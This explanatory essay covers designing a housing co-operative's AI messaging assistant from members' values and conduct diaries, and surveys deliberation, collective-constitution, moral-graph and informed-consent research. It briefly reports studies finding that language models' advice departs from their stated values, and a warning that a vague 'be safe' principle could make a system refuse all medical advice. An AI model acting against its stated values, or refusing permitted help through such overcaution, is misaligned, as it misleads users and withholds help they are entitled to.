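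Chang and colleagues present the rise in 2023 as a result of the deliberations, but the table of these figures covers only the participants. The share of people who have ever used a chatbot would tend to rise in any group, because those who have tried one stay in the count. Some participants may also have realised during the weekend that a tool they already used was a chatbot. The figures probably reflect some curiosity, but trying a product after two days of talking about it is much easier than giving up a bad habit.

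So there is little reason to expect the co-operative's members to behave much better after a good discussion. Webb and Sheeran's experiments also suggest this, since quite large changes in intention led to only small changes in behaviour. To test it, members could keep diaries for a second fortnight. But if regretted gossip fell from 6 messages in 60 to 3 in 60, the drop could easily be due to chance. Members who had just agreed that gossip was wrong might also be less inclined to write it down, so the diaries could show an improvement even if behaviour had not changed.

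The deliberation could produce a good rule for the assistant even if members often forget to follow it themselves. But if hardly anyone follows it six months later, the members should ask whether the rule demands too much.

### Shame and conformity

Participants in these forums had little to lose by changing their minds about AI glasses. But if a community member admits that she passed on news of a neighbour's bankruptcy because she was bored, she will go on meeting him for years. She may therefore say nothing, drop out, or call for a stricter rule than she believes in to seem sorry. Others may mistake the apparent agreement for real agreement and join it. In Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, people judging the length of lines went along with a group's plainly wrong answer about a third of the time, even though they had nothing to be ashamed of. They did so much less often when they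 could write down their answers privately.

One safeguard is private reflection before the meeting. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Revel, 2026) tested this with 1,173 Americans in 391 small groups. Some participants first reflected with a chatbot that asked questions without steering them, some reflected unaided and some did not reflect. Groups that used the chatbot scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than groups with no reflection on an index of discussion quality, which measures how well people justify their views and how they treat opposing arguments. If scores follow a bell curve, the average group with the chatbot did better than about 62% of the groups without reflection. The benefit was greatest in groups whose members disagreed.

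The advantage over unaided reflection was nearly as large, at 0.27. Time to think alone seems to have achieved very little, so the co-operative should give members specific questions, such as what they would have wanted if the message had been about them. The index measures how people argue, not how honest they are about themselves, so a group could score well even if everyone in it kept quiet about the worst thing they had done.

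Another safeguard is to anonymise the cases. A facilitator could present "a message to forty people about a neighbour's illness, asking for help with meals" without names. In a building of thirty people, everybody would still know who had been in hospital, so the facilitator would have to change the illness or combine several messages into one case. That could remove details that matter, such as whether the sender had asked permission. Senders should therefore first explain privately what they intended and which details have to stay.

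The group can also discuss patterns of behaviour instead of individuals. It could start from the fact that 15 of the 60 messages arranged help and 6 were gossip, and ask what makes each kind likely. This works less well if one person wrote all six gossip messages, because she will know and others may guess. RadicalxChange published only totals and unattributed statements, but it did not compare the session with one where people knew who said what. There is much less evidence for these two safeguards than for guided reflection. Revel's participants were not discussing their own misconduct either.

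### Making excuses together

People who share a fault can persuade each other that it is a virtue. A few members might say that everyone passes on news and nobody has complained, and the rest would have a motive to agree because they have done it too. The group would then call its lower standards a considered judgement. The psychologist Ziva Kunda distinguished reasoning towards a conclusion people want from reasoning that aims to be accurate. As *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* summarises her work, people are more likely to aim for accuracy when they think their views will matter and when they have to share their reasons.

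Deliberation provides both conditions, which is a serious argument for it. But Kunda's conclusion is less reassuring when people are discussing their own conduct. Someone who has to explain in public why she gossiped has a strong motive to find a flattering reason. Anonymised cases should help too, because the author does not have to defend herself. The group could also judge a case before learning that it came from its own diaries. We cannot tell from the forums on climate and AI whether these precautions work, because participants there had nothing to excuse.

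### Confident speakers and empty chairs

Some people talk more than others, and in a building they may also chair the committee or hold the spare keys. The Stanford software addresses this with a speaking queue and prompts. In the forum on AI glasses, more than 90% of participants agreed that the platform gave everyone an opportunity to take part, but 20% thought that it sometimes tried to influence the group's opinions. Giving everyone an opportunity to speak doesn't give them equal influence, since a persuasive person can sway others in 45 seconds. The co-operative could collect written views first and have the facilitator read them out in random order, so that everyone hears the committee chair's opinion as one of thirty before he argues for it.

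A speaking queue doesn't help people who are absent. In Serban's *Deliberating AI in India*, 271 of the 570 people in the treatment and control groups completed the final survey. Those who drop out may be busier, less comfortable with the technology or less impressed by the idea. Similarly, the members most likely to miss the co-operative's meeting include those who work nights, care for a relative or are in hospital. Members in hospital have the most at stake in a rule about announcing illnesses. The facilitator could visit them beforehand and bring their views to the meeting, but they would still be unable to answer objections.

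The political theorist Cristina Lafont argues that if participants change their minds, their conclusions will differ from what everyone else still thinks, so the people who stayed away may not feel the result represents them. Suppose eighteen members attend and agree that the assistant may pass on news of an illness to people who can help. The other twelve were last told that personal matters are private, and would learn of the new rule only when the assistant applied it to a message about them. The eighteen should therefore treat their agreement as a draft, send it to the others with their reasons, and allow time for objections before anyone builds it into the assistant.

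## Turning the outcome into instructions for an AI system

Suppose the twelve absent members accept the other eighteen's agreement that the assistant may pass on news of an illness to people who can help. A developer still cannot build this into the assistant, because "people who can help" could mean the two neighbours with a car or the whole staircase, and the agreement doesn't cover debts, gossip or emergencies. The members have to write their decision in a form that a system can follow, and some forms preserve much more of what they learned by comparing their vote with their diaries.

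### Four forms the agreement could take

| Form | What the co-operative would write | What it keeps of the difference between words and conduct | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| General principles | "Respect neighbours' privacy" and "help people in need" | The values members profess | When and why members set one value aside for the other |
| Rules and cases for particular contexts | "Ask for help without naming the illness", with the hospital message as an example | The situations where conduct departed from the vote, and what members decided about them | The reasons, unless someone adds them, and any situation nobody foresaw |
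| Moral graph | Descriptions of several values, with votes on which is wiser when a neighbour is ill | The reasons behind both the vote and the messages | Whether the people who describe a value live by it |
| Preference data | Many pairs of draft messages, with the version members picked | What people choose when they see a concrete message | Why they chose it and whether they would stand by it |

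General principles are easy to write but give an AI system little guidance. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Tan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a student who asks an AI system for the answers to a take-home exam. A system instructed to be helpful could give the answers, refuse so that the student learns, or explain the concepts without giving the answers. Similarly, the co-operative's two principles support both sending the hospital message and refusing to send it.

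Preference data show which concrete messages people choose, but not why. A member who picks the chattier of two drafts may value openness or just find it more fun to read. The wording of the question also matters, because "Which would you send?" is about habits, while "Which should the assistant send?" is about ideals. A developer who mixes the answers can no longer separate the two.

Rules with cases suit the co-operative because the diaries already supply the cases. None of the four forms records a mismatch unless somebody adds it, so the co-operative could attach a note to each instruction with the vote, the diary count, the senders' explanations and the decision. The note on illness would show that the meeting chose to allow requests for help, but in a narrower form than members had been sending. Someone reading the rule two years later could see that the exception was deliberate.

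### Principles and rules written with the public

Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project tried general principles in their 2023 pilot with about a thousand Americans. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) divides the work into gathering public input, transforming it, and training and evaluating a model. Participants wrote statements on Pol.is about how a chatbot should behave, and voted on each other's. The researchers favoured statements with support across groups that otherwise voted differently, an approach called bridging. Suppose one group has 20 people and another has 10. A statement supported by all 20 in the larger group and 1 in the smaller gets 21 votes, while a statement supported by 13 and 7 gets 20. Bridging favours the statement with 20 votes because most people in both groups support it.

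Four of the researchers turned the statements into principles. Anthropic trained a model on these using Constitutional AI, in which a language model uses written principles to choose between responses, replacing many of the choices made by human raters. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) reports that the resulting model performed at least as well as the one trained on the company's own constitution. This result matters because it shows that public input need not make a model worse, but it doesn't show that the model behaved as participants wanted. Bridging also tends to reward statements too vague for anyone to oppose. One of the principles, for example, was "Choose the response that has the most good qualities."

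OpenAI has sought public input on its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* mentions pilot studies in which about 1,000 people reviewed models' behaviour and proposed rules. For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people worldwide and compared their views with the Spec. Respondents largely agreed with the Spec, and OpenAI changed it based on the disagreements. *Our approach to the Model Spec* lists collective alignment among the public feedback mechanisms the company is investing in.

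OpenAI's comparison resembles step 3 of the community exercise, but it compares what people say with what a company has written. Participants in all of these projects judged statements or a machine's behaviour, and nobody recorded how the participants themselves behaved. The projects would therefore miss the inconsistency if someone voted that an AI should protect privacy and then read a friend's messages aloud to others.

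### From a slogan to a moral graph

Oliver Klingefjord, Ryan Lowe and Joe Edelman got a step closer to people's actual behaviour in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* by asking participants about choices they remembered making. Their method, Moral Graph Elicitation, starts with a question that somebody might ask ChatGPT. In their trial, participants picked one of three questions: a Christian girl asks whether to have an abortion, a parent asks how to make a ten-year-old do his homework, or someone asks what weapons the rioters of 6 January 2021 used.

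A chatbot running on GPT-4 then asks the participant what ChatGPT should consider in its response. People often begin with a slogan or a rule. The chatbot may ask what good thing the rule protects, when the participant has lived by it, or whom they admire for doing so. It keeps returning to what the person paid attention to when choosing. It then uses the answers to draft a values card with a title, a short summary and a list of things to attend to. The list should leave out anything merely instrumental, in keeping with Taylor's definition of values. The card "Igniting Curiosity", for example, lists signs of genuine curiosity and opportunities to guide someone towards their passions. The participant can edit the card, and the system merges cards if someone using them would attend to exactly the same things.

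In a published transcript of this interview, the participant began by saying that abortion is murder. When the chatbot asked about her own decisions, she recalled thinking she was pregnant while at college. She said she would have had an abortion because she was more concerned about herself then, but had since matured in her faith. A survey would not have uncovered this difference between what she professes and what she would once have done. The card, titled "Religious Adherence", leaves it out. It lists situations in which beliefs guide decisions, feelings of loyalty, actions that fit the beliefs and the consequences of not following them.

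Her approval of the card was also shaky. She said she was not satisfied with it and wanted it to apply only to Christians. The chatbot assured her that the process concerned only ChatGPT's interactions with her, and she accepted the card with the same reservation. But *OpenAI x DFT*, an early report from the researchers' organisation, the Meaning Alignment Institute, describes the project's aim as one model that people of all political groups could consider wise. Participants should know whether they are setting up their own assistant or helping to write rules for everyone.

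After the interview, participants compare values. One value is wiser than another in a given context if someone who learns to choose by it no longer needs the other. The wiser value may clarify what mattered about the other, or balance it with further concerns. GPT-4 writes short stories about people who move from one value to another. Each participant reads three and says whether the person became wiser (yes, no or not sure). In one story, a narrator who used to rely on discipline learns that curiosity leads to achievement more effectively. Where participants broadly agree that the person became wiser, the system draws an arrow, or edge, towards the wiser value's card. A moral graph consists of these cards and edges, with a context attached to each edge.

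The method ranks the cards using PageRank, an algorithm developed for ranking web pages. A card scores well if it is judged wiser than other cards that score well. Suppose one member of the co-operative judges protecting privacy wiser than making sure everyone knows, and another judges finding help discreetly wiser than protecting privacy. Protecting privacy and finding help discreetly have one vote each, but finding help discreetly scores higher because it was preferred to a card that had a vote of its own. With PageRank's usual settings, making sure everyone knows scores 0.18, protecting privacy 0.34 and finding help discreetly 0.47.

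A moral graph could record a value–action gap directly. If a member says she passed on news because it made a good story, but now thinks it wiser to ask first, the graph could include an edge from the value she acted on to the one she professes. The published graph doesn't mark which values people acted on, but the co-operative could mark them in its own.

### The trial with 500 Americans

The 500 participants were representative of the United States in age, sex and political affiliation. They took a median of 15 minutes, and 97% arrived at a values card. The finished graph had 85 values and 100 edges.

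In a survey afterwards, 89.1% of participants felt well represented by the process, and 89% thought the graph was fair. But the fairness question covered only three of the 85 cards. Participants saw their own card beside one that others had voted wiser and one that others had voted less wise, and said whether their value had ended up in a fair position. An appendix describes the 89% as people who endorsed the wiser value ahead of their own, which is a stronger claim.

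For comparison, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman ran two Pol.is exercises with 300 people each, one of which repeated the question from Collective Constitutional AI. Their own method scored higher on every question they compared. Some of this advantage may come from the interview format, since people are likely to feel heard when a chatbot talks with them for several minutes and thanks them for their thoughts.

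The researchers also looked at whether the graph brings out relevant experience. In 60 conversations, a participant said she had had an abortion or considered one. The most common value in these conversations, "Informed Autonomy", came up in 22% of them, or about 13. As the researchers counted more edges, it rose to the top under PageRank but slipped slightly in a simple vote count. This is encouraging for a community in which a few people know what it is like to be ill, but it concerns only one value in one scenario.

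Each edge rested on few votes. With three stories each, 500 people could cast at most 1,500 votes, or an average of 15 per edge. A persuasive story could also sway voters, and the researchers acknowledge that GPT-4's biases may affect the result. In another test, participants were about as likely to endorse cards written for their own scenario (38.2%) as cards written for the other two (38.3%). The researchers take this as evidence that the values generalise. It could also mean that some cards, like the constitutions the researchers criticise, are broad enough to fit almost anything.

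Nobody checked the choices participants remembered, which is the main limitation for comparing words with conduct. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman argue that values cards are harder to fabricate than slogans, because people learn what to attend to by acting on a value regularly. This is plausible, but the chatbot also asks people to describe somebody they admire. A participant could describe her grandmother's discretion in detail without being discreet herself. In the co-operative, the interview could start from a message in the member's diary instead of a memory.

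The researchers did not train a model on the graph. They showed one conversation in which GPT-4 chose suitable cards from the graph while advising a parent whose child would not take his medication. *OpenAI x DFT* warns that participants had judged only the process, and that their satisfaction would probably fall once a graph had real consequences that some of them disliked.

### What came after the trial

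In *Wise AI*, Klingefjord then proposed to fine-tune an open model within four to six months and to publish a dataset and an academic paper. His closing report on the grant is two sentences long and gives no results. The Meaning Alignment Institute released a model in 2024, described in *WiseLLama-8B*. It was trained on synthetic conversations in which a chain of prompts was used to work out what to attend to in each situation, so the 500 Americans' cards apparently were not used directly. The model tags passages of its answers with the values behind them. No paper accompanies it, and there is still no published test of whether a model trained on people's moral graph behaves as they would want.

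The Meaning Alignment Institute announced a broader research programme, Full-Stack Alignment, in July 2025. In their paper on the programme, Edelman and colleagues argue that aligning an AI system with its operator is not enough if the operator's own goals conflict with what people value. For example, a user's wish for connection can become a count of daily users on a platform and then quarterly revenue in the market. Edelman and colleagues propose "thick models of value", which place some structure on what counts as a value without prescribing which values people should hold.

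They suggest that a rule should be connected to what people actually practise or accept to qualify as a norm, which is especially relevant to a community that studies its own conduct. They point to research in which artificial agents detect norms by looking for collective behaviour that individual desires do not explain. If the co-operative's members regularly kept quiet about news they would have enjoyed telling, that would be good evidence of a norm of discretion, but the members' diaries would not show it because they list only messages sent.

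Edelman and colleagues say that thick models are still mostly theoretical and have few implementations. They also leave open whether Moral Graph Elicitation can work with larger and more diverse populations.

### A rule for the co-operative's assistant

The thirty members choose a rule with examples because they have neither the data nor the money to train a model. Their draft covers any message that would reveal a neighbour's health or financial problems.

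1. The assistant asks whether the neighbour has agreed that these recipients may know.
2. If so, it sends the message.
3. If not, it suggests asking the neighbour and offers to draft the question.
4. If the neighbour is ill and needs help before anyone can reach them, it writes to people who can give that help. It names the task and leaves out the illness.
5. It declines to help with any other such message and explains why.

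The members could not agree on an exception for money, so for now instruction 5 also applies to messages about debts. They mark this point "contested", one of the labels that Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues proposed for constitutions.

They test the draft on three messages and compare it with a rule based only on the vote and one based only on the diaries.

| Message | Vote alone | Diaries alone | Draft rule |
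|---|---|---|---|
| To the whole staircase: the man on the second floor is home after his operation and needs shopping today. He isn't answering his phone. | Refuses | Sends it to everyone | Asks the two neighbours with a car to do his shopping |
| To a friend upstairs: the woman on the fourth floor is behind with her rent. She has not agreed to anyone knowing. | Refuses | Helps to write it | Refuses and explains why |
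| To a neighbour who is a nurse: the man on the second floor has collapsed, and he had a heart operation last week. | Refuses | Has no similar message to learn from | Asks the nurse to come but leaves out the operation |

As with the 24 disclosures, a rule based only on the vote blocks help, and a rule based only on the diaries allows gossip. The vote-based rule handles the rent message well, so members who tested only gossip might conclude that the vote was enough.

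The third message shows that the agreed rule is wrong as well. The nurse needs to know about the heart operation, but an assistant following the draft would remove it. No emergency happened during the fortnight of diaries, and nobody thought of one at the meeting. The members therefore add that in an emergency the assistant passes on whatever the people giving help need to know. They attach all three messages to the rule as examples.

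The rule still relies on the sender's honesty about permission. It only governs what the assistant helps with, so anyone can still send gossip from their own phone.

### Testing what the assistant does

A language model may state the rule correctly and still not follow it. Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026), in *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, used a framework called VALDI to compare models' stated values with the advice they gave on 4,941 written dilemmas. For each dilemma, a model stated whether the advice should encourage, discourage or stay neutral on each of ten values from Schwartz's theory. It then wrote the advice twice, once immediately and once after four steps of reasoning. Another language model identified the values in the advice.

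On a scale where 1 is a perfect match and random labels score about 0.30, GPT-4o scored 0.45 when it answered immediately and 0.42 after reasoning. In a test on about 500 dilemmas, reasoning also lowered the scores of two smaller open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, but slightly raised Gemini 3 Flash's. The scores probably overstate the gap between stated values and advice. VALDI treats a value missing from the advice as neutral, so a model that endorsed security scores lower if its advice has no reason to mention it. GPT-4o is also an old model by 2026 standards. Even so, the co-operative should not assume that an assistant which explains its reasoning well will act on it. Rakshit and colleagues report that checking and rewriting the finished response improved the match more reliably than correcting the reasoning, which suggests that the co-operative should check the assistant's messages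 before it sends them.

The size of such a gap also depends heavily on how researchers ask. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, had 24 models rank 16 values, first by comparing them in the abstract and then by choosing between actions in 3,000 dilemmas. When Llama 3.1 405B always had to choose, the correlation between its two rankings was about 0.2. It rose to about 0.7 when the model could answer "depends" or "equal preference" in the abstract comparisons, because this filtered out weak preferences. When models could also avoid choosing in the dilemmas, the correlation for many of them fell to around zero or below, because so many answers were neutral that few preferences remained to rank.

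Mahajan and colleagues then put each model's own stated ranking into its instructions. This did not reliably bring the models' choices closer to their rankings, and Claude models consistently did worse. The researchers cite earlier work in which similar instructions improved alignment by about 23% with three values but only about 4% with six. A short rule for one kind of message may therefore work better than a long list of values, though neither study tested such a rule.

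Both studies use written answers to invented dilemmas as evidence of how models act, so neither shows what a model does when it can really send a message. The co-operative needs to test the complete assistant, including its option to ask a question, on realistic requests. The members could use reworded versions of their diary messages, sent to dummy accounts. Three successes would prove little, because an assistant that mishandles one message in twenty at random will get three right about 86% of the time. Over 60 messages, it would make at least one mistake about 95% of the time.

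### Who approves and revises the rule

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* objects that the collective constitutional process involves a kind of majority rule, in which the principles that most participants choose govern. Bridging reduces this but doesn't remove it. In the co-operative, a simple majority of the eighteen who came to the meeting is ten people, a third of the building, and all ten might be healthy.

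All thirty members should therefore vote privately on whether to approve the exact wording and the examples. A two-thirds threshold would require twenty votes. Even if the wording is approved, a member should be able to ask for stricter treatment of news about herself, such as no messages about her health without her permission except in an emergency. This inconveniences the others little and protects people whom the majority may overlook. The developer can advise on what the assistant can do but should not decide which neighbours may hear about a member's operation.

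The members also need a way to change the rule, as Hadfield's criticism of static documents implies. OpenAI describes a process for changing individual parts of its Model Spec in response to real-world use and feedback. The co-operative could let any member report a message that the assistant handled badly, and review the reports every six months. Between reviews, a small elected group might suspend an instruction that is causing harm, but only the full membership should replace it. A member who withdraws may also want the group to remove examples based on her diary, which a later section discusses.

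Edelman and colleagues warn that adding "but be safe" to a system's principles might make it refuse to give any medical advice. Because small changes can have large effects, the developer should run the full set of test messages after every change to the rule. The developer should also run them whenever the supplier updates the underlying model, since the assistant may then behave differently even with the same instructions.

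## Consent to having one's conduct compared with one's words

The co-operative's rule about illness exists only because members wrote down what they had told each other about their neighbours. Someone has to ask for their consent before they start writing, and agreeing to keep a diary doesn't mean agreeing to let a researcher check it against their votes. A member might gladly keep a diary to help design an assistant, but feel ambushed if a researcher then made that comparison.

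### What makes consent valid

Consent is valid if the person is able to give it, understands what they are agreeing to, agrees to something specific and has a real choice. A member with advanced dementia may be unable to judge what a diary could reveal about her. Someone told only that this was "a study of communication" does not know what they are agreeing to, and someone who agreed to keep a diary has not specifically agreed to have it compared with the values they profess. A member may also say yes only because the committee chair asked.

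The best-known ethical standard is the World Medical Association's *Declaration of Helsinki* (2024). It covers medical research, including research on identifiable data, but researchers in other fields often follow it too. It requires researchers to explain in plain language the aims, methods, risks and funding, and participants' right to refuse or leave without reprisal. Practical Neurology's *Updated World Medical Association Declaration of Helsinki for Medical Research Ethics Released* (2024) lists informed consent "as an ongoing process" among the topics of the latest revision. Ongoing consent suits the community exercise because the most uncomfortable steps come after the diary.

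The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines consent as freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. Consent to the use of sensitive information, such as health data, must also be explicit. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's data protection authorities, applies these rules to research in its *Guidelines 1/2026 on processing of personal data for scientific research purposes* (2026). It treats consent to take part in a study separately from consent to the use of one's data. One form can ask for both if people can tell the questions apart, but a particularly complex or sensitive project may need two forms. The co-operative should use two because its diaries contain a lot about illnesses and debts.

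Consent is one of several legal grounds for using personal data. A university, for example, might instead rely on a public task that the law gives it, but it may still have an ethical duty to ask people whether they want to take part.

### Whether the exercise counts as research

Researchers may define the purpose less precisely than other organisations when they ask for consent, so it matters whether the exercise is research. The EDPB looks for a systematic method, ethical standards, results that others can check, qualified and independent researchers, an aim of adding to society's knowledge, and the potential to contribute something new. In its examples, a start-up's published study of bias in AI, done with a university under ethical review, counts as research, but a retailer's analysis of customers' purchases to plan its marketing does not.

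The co-operative would probably qualify if it worked with a university in the same way. A developer who collected identical diaries just to build an assistant probably would not qualify, and would have to say exactly what the diaries were for.

The law may soon change. The EDPB adopted its guidelines in April 2026 as a draft for public consultation, and on 21 October the Council of the EU agreed its position on amending the GDPR. According to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026), the Council wants a clearer definition of scientific research, some exemptions for it, and lighter duties to inform people in low-risk situations. The privacy group noyb is much more critical. According to The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use*, noyb believes companies that train or use AI would be presumed to have an overriding "legitimate interest" in people's data and would not need their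 consent.

The Council's position is not yet law. Negotiations with the European Parliament can begin only once the Parliament has its own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. If the change passes and noyb is right about it, a developer might be able to train a model on the co-operative's diaries without asking anyone. That would be foolish, because members who found out would stop keeping honest diaries.

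### Telling people changes what they do

Members who know that a researcher will compare their diaries with their vote may hesitate to pass on news, or to record that they did. If nobody tells them, they will behave more naturally, but the researcher will have deceived them about the part of the exercise they are most likely to refuse.

How much people change their behaviour depends on how researchers observe them. In a 2014 study at a Toronto hospital, Jocelyn Srigley and colleagues used electronic monitoring to count how often staff cleaned their hands, and found that staff did so about three times as often when an auditor was in sight. This is a discouraging precedent for the co-operative, because hospital staff also profess a value they sometimes neglect.

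Recording one's own behaviour can also change it. Stacy Clemes and Richard Parker (2009) gave adults step counters and told them the devices monitored posture. When the same people knew what the devices were and logged their steps in a diary, they took roughly a fifth more steps. Knowing about the counter without keeping a diary made less difference.

Research with the Electronically Activated Recorder, developed by the psychologist Matthias Mehl and his colleagues, is more encouraging. People carry a device that typically records 30 seconds of sound every 12.5 minutes, or 4% of the time. They can't tell when it is recording, and can delete clips before a researcher hears them. Wearers tend to be self-conscious at first but say they stop noticing the device, often within hours. This doesn't show that they behave normally, because someone who has forgotten the device by the afternoon may have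 cancelled an awkward phone call that morning because of it. To measure the device's effect on behaviour, researchers would need to record a comparable group in secret.

The co-operative's diaries are more like the step log than the recorder, because members have to stop and write down each message. If members held back half their usual gossip because they knew about the comparison, they would otherwise have regretted 12 messages out of 66 (18%) instead of 6 out of 60 (10%).

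That would be a serious error if the aim were to measure how much the members gossip. But the members mainly need examples to discuss, and even a subdued fortnight produced 24 messages. A rule for the assistant can be sound even if the members underestimate how often they will need it. The co-operative can therefore accept some distortion much more easily than deceiving its members.

### Ways to reduce the conflict

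One remedy is to tell members everything and leave the first week of diaries out of the comparison, while they get used to writing. If disclosures in the diaries rise from 8 in the first week to 16 in the second, members may have been holding back at first, or they may have had more to disclose because, for example, somebody came home from hospital. A settling-in period probably helps less with diaries than with a recorder, because people can forget that a recorder is running but are always aware of a diary while writing in it.

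Another option is to hide the comparison and explain it afterwards, in a debriefing where members can take back their diaries. Clemes and Parker's posture story worked this way, but it concealed a step count, which is unlikely to embarrass anyone in front of their neighbours. The law also leaves little room for concealment. The EDPB accepts "covert research", in which researchers do not inform people individually, only where strictly necessary and with safeguards such as ethical review. One of its examples is a study of reports of suspected child abuse, in which the accused would inevitably object if they knew. The exemption applies to data that researchers did not collect directly from the person. The co-operative's members write their own diaries, so a researcher has to tell them the purpose when collecting them.

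In a milder version, which withholds less, the researcher tells members that the study will compare their diaries with some of the ten values on the ballot, but doesn't say which ones until the fortnight is over. Members agree to this beforehand. Someone who wanted to look good would find it tiring, because they would have to be on their best behaviour about all ten values.

In private comparison, each member compares their own diary with their own vote, and nobody else sees either. This removes most of the shame and therefore much of the reason to falsify the diary. Watching themselves still affects how members behave, and nobody can check whether they made the comparison honestly. The group learns nothing unless members choose to share a case or a total.

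The best arrangement for the co-operative is for the researcher to explain the whole exercise at the start. Each member then privately reviews the mismatches between their own words and conduct before deciding what to pass on.

### What nobody can foresee

Even after full disclosure, a member cannot know what she will learn about herself from the comparison. She may expect to find a few careless messages and discover that nearly all of them concern one neighbour, whom she had thought she liked. Researchers can't warn her, because they don't know either, and once she has seen it she can't go back to not knowing. They can describe the kinds of things other people have found, and let her stop before she looks.

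The other unknown is how later AI systems will use the result. Members may agree to a rule for one assistant that drafts messages. Two years later, the supplier might offer an assistant that listens in the stairwell, or another housing association might ask for the rule and its examples. Consent that members signed before the diaries began can hardly count as informed agreement to either use.

### Asking once or asking again

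People can give consent in several ways, which differ in how they deal with purposes that nobody knows yet.

With **one-off consent**, a member agrees once, at the start, to everything the form describes. This is simple and works well for a questionnaire, but in the co-operative, members would have to accept the consequences of a diary they have not yet written.

**Broad consent** covers an area of research whose individual projects will be defined later. The European Data Protection Board accepts this if researchers define the area as clearly as possible, and it rejects "scientific research" alone as too vague. It also expects safeguards, such as a web page about each new project, an independent oversight body or an expiry date. In its example, a hospital network makes patients' data available to researchers on this basis and, after five years, asks patients again before adding data from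 new treatment.

**Dynamic consent** means asking participants again whenever a new purpose becomes known. The EDPB considers it often appropriate where researchers have a close and prolonged relationship with participants. But people who get a request every month start agreeing without reading it.

**Staged consent** fixes the decision points in advance, so members know how many there are and what each covers. It suits the six steps well because they have a clear order and become more revealing as they go on.

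| Step | What the researcher asks the member | If the member declines |
|---|---|---|
| 1. State values | May the group use your answers in its totals? | The totals leave them out |
| 2. Record conduct | Will you keep a diary for two weeks, knowing that a comparison is planned? | The member can still join the discussion |
| 3. Compare | Now that you have reread your diary, may I compare it with your answers? | The member keeps or destroys the diary |
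| 4. Explain | Will you tell me in private what you had in mind? | The mismatch goes no further |
| 5. Deliberate | Which of your cases may the group discuss, and in what words? | The group uses other cases |
| 6. Specify | May this assistant's rule include an example based on your message? | The developer writes a different example |

Silence counts as a no at every step, and any use beyond this assistant needs a new request for consent. The co-operative therefore switches to dynamic consent after step 6.

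People with the most to hide have the most reason to stop at step 3, so the remaining diaries can understate how much members gossip. If two members wrote four of the six regretted messages and nothing else, and both withheld their diaries, gossip's recorded share would fall from 10% (6 of 60 messages) to about 4% (2 of 56). The group should publish how many people stopped at each step, as long as the numbers are large enough not to identify anyone.

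### What Anthropic told its participants

Anthropic's studies with its Interviewer tool are a useful comparison because the company began by asking people about AI and later linked some respondents' answers to their own use of it. In the first test, 1,250 professionals gave informed consent for Anthropic to analyse their interviews and publish the transcripts. Anthropic compared their answers with other people's conversations, so nobody needed to consent to having their answers compared with their own conduct.

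In December 2025, Anthropic interviewed almost 81,000 people. Its terms for the interviews covered research, publication, improvements to its models and services, and storage for up to five years. If Anthropic analysed the interviews alongside identifiable account information, it was to anonymise the analysis, for instance by aggregating it. The terms did not specifically mention comparing answers with usage. They did explain that if a user had switched on Claude's memory feature, Claude might draw on their earlier conversations during the interview. For these users, the interviewer could therefore have access to some evidence of their conduct as well as their answers.

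The terms for sessions from 23 March 2026 are more explicit. Anthropic says it may combine a person's responses with "aggregated, privacy-preserving summaries" of their Claude usage to understand how the two relate. It may also analyse one person's answers to several studies together to see how their views change.

A monthly survey followed in April. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) mentions combining the answers with usage data, but not in its reply to "How will you use the data?", where it refers readers to a supplemental privacy policy. In that policy, Anthropic says it may combine responses with other account data for aggregated analysis. It lists consent, where requested, as one legal ground for research and model training, alongside scientific research and its own legitimate interests.

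Anthropic reports that it then linked respondents to their sessions from mid-May to early June, leaving out anyone with fewer than five sessions. It also says that it tells all interviewees how it plans to use their responses before they agree. Respondents could have learned about the link from the announcement or the terms, but those who read only the answer about data use would not have known about it unless it was in the invitation.

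This seems a fairly minor shortcoming for group averages. Anthropic did not publish any individual's mismatch, and little is at stake in learning that heavy delegators are optimistic about their pay. The co-operative would need a much plainer sentence than "we may combine your responses", one that tells members a researcher will compare their diary with their vote and show them where the two differ.

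Anthropic lists another set of terms for interviews after 29 September 2026, so people who answered in December, April and October agreed to different things. Under dynamic consent, the company would have to ask the earlier participants again before using their answers for a new purpose.

### Pressure to join

A member can understand every word of a consent form and still not be free to refuse. If twenty-nine neighbours have signed, the thirtieth looks as though she has something to hide. The committee chair may also decide whose kitchen gets repaired first, which can put pressure on her to sign even if no one threatens her.

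The EDPB advises against relying on consent when a power imbalance raises any doubt that people are free to refuse, and gives pupils, prisoners and unemployed people as examples. The WMA's declaration requires someone independent of the relationship to ask for consent when a potential participant depends on the researcher. In the co-operative, the outside facilitator should therefore ask each member in private, and the committee should never learn who declined. To keep this hidden, everyone could hand in a sealed envelope at the end of the fortnight, with or without a diary in it. The assistant must work equally well for people who stayed out.

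Payment can also pressure people to take part. The EDPB sees little problem in compensating people for income they lose by taking part, but is more doubtful about sums that form a significant part of their regular income. A voucher for an evening's work is fine, but three months' free rent would make it very hard for a member in arrears to say no, and such members have particular reason to fear a diary about who owes what.

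Consent is harder still to secure in a workplace. An employer who compares what staff say about honesty with their message logs can promise not to punish anyone, but the staff have no way to verify that the promise is kept. An outside body would have to run the exercise and keep individual results from the employer, and even then many employees would reasonably suspect that declining would hurt their careers.

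### A community's approval and a member's consent

The comparison will describe the whole building, including people who kept no diary. If outsiders learn that residents gossip about the sick, it will reflect badly on all thirty residents. This is a reason to seek consent from the community as well as from its individual members.

Indigenous peoples have done the most to establish this principle, often after bad experiences. From 1990, researchers at Arizona State University collected blood from members of the Havasupai Tribe, who were worried about diabetes. Researchers later also used the samples to study schizophrenia, inbreeding and ancient migration. The consent form referred broadly to behavioural and medical disorders, but many donors believed they had agreed only to diabetes research. The migration research also contradicted the tribe's account of its origins, which affected people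 who had never given blood. The tribe sued, and in 2010 the university agreed to pay $700,000 to 41 members and return the samples.

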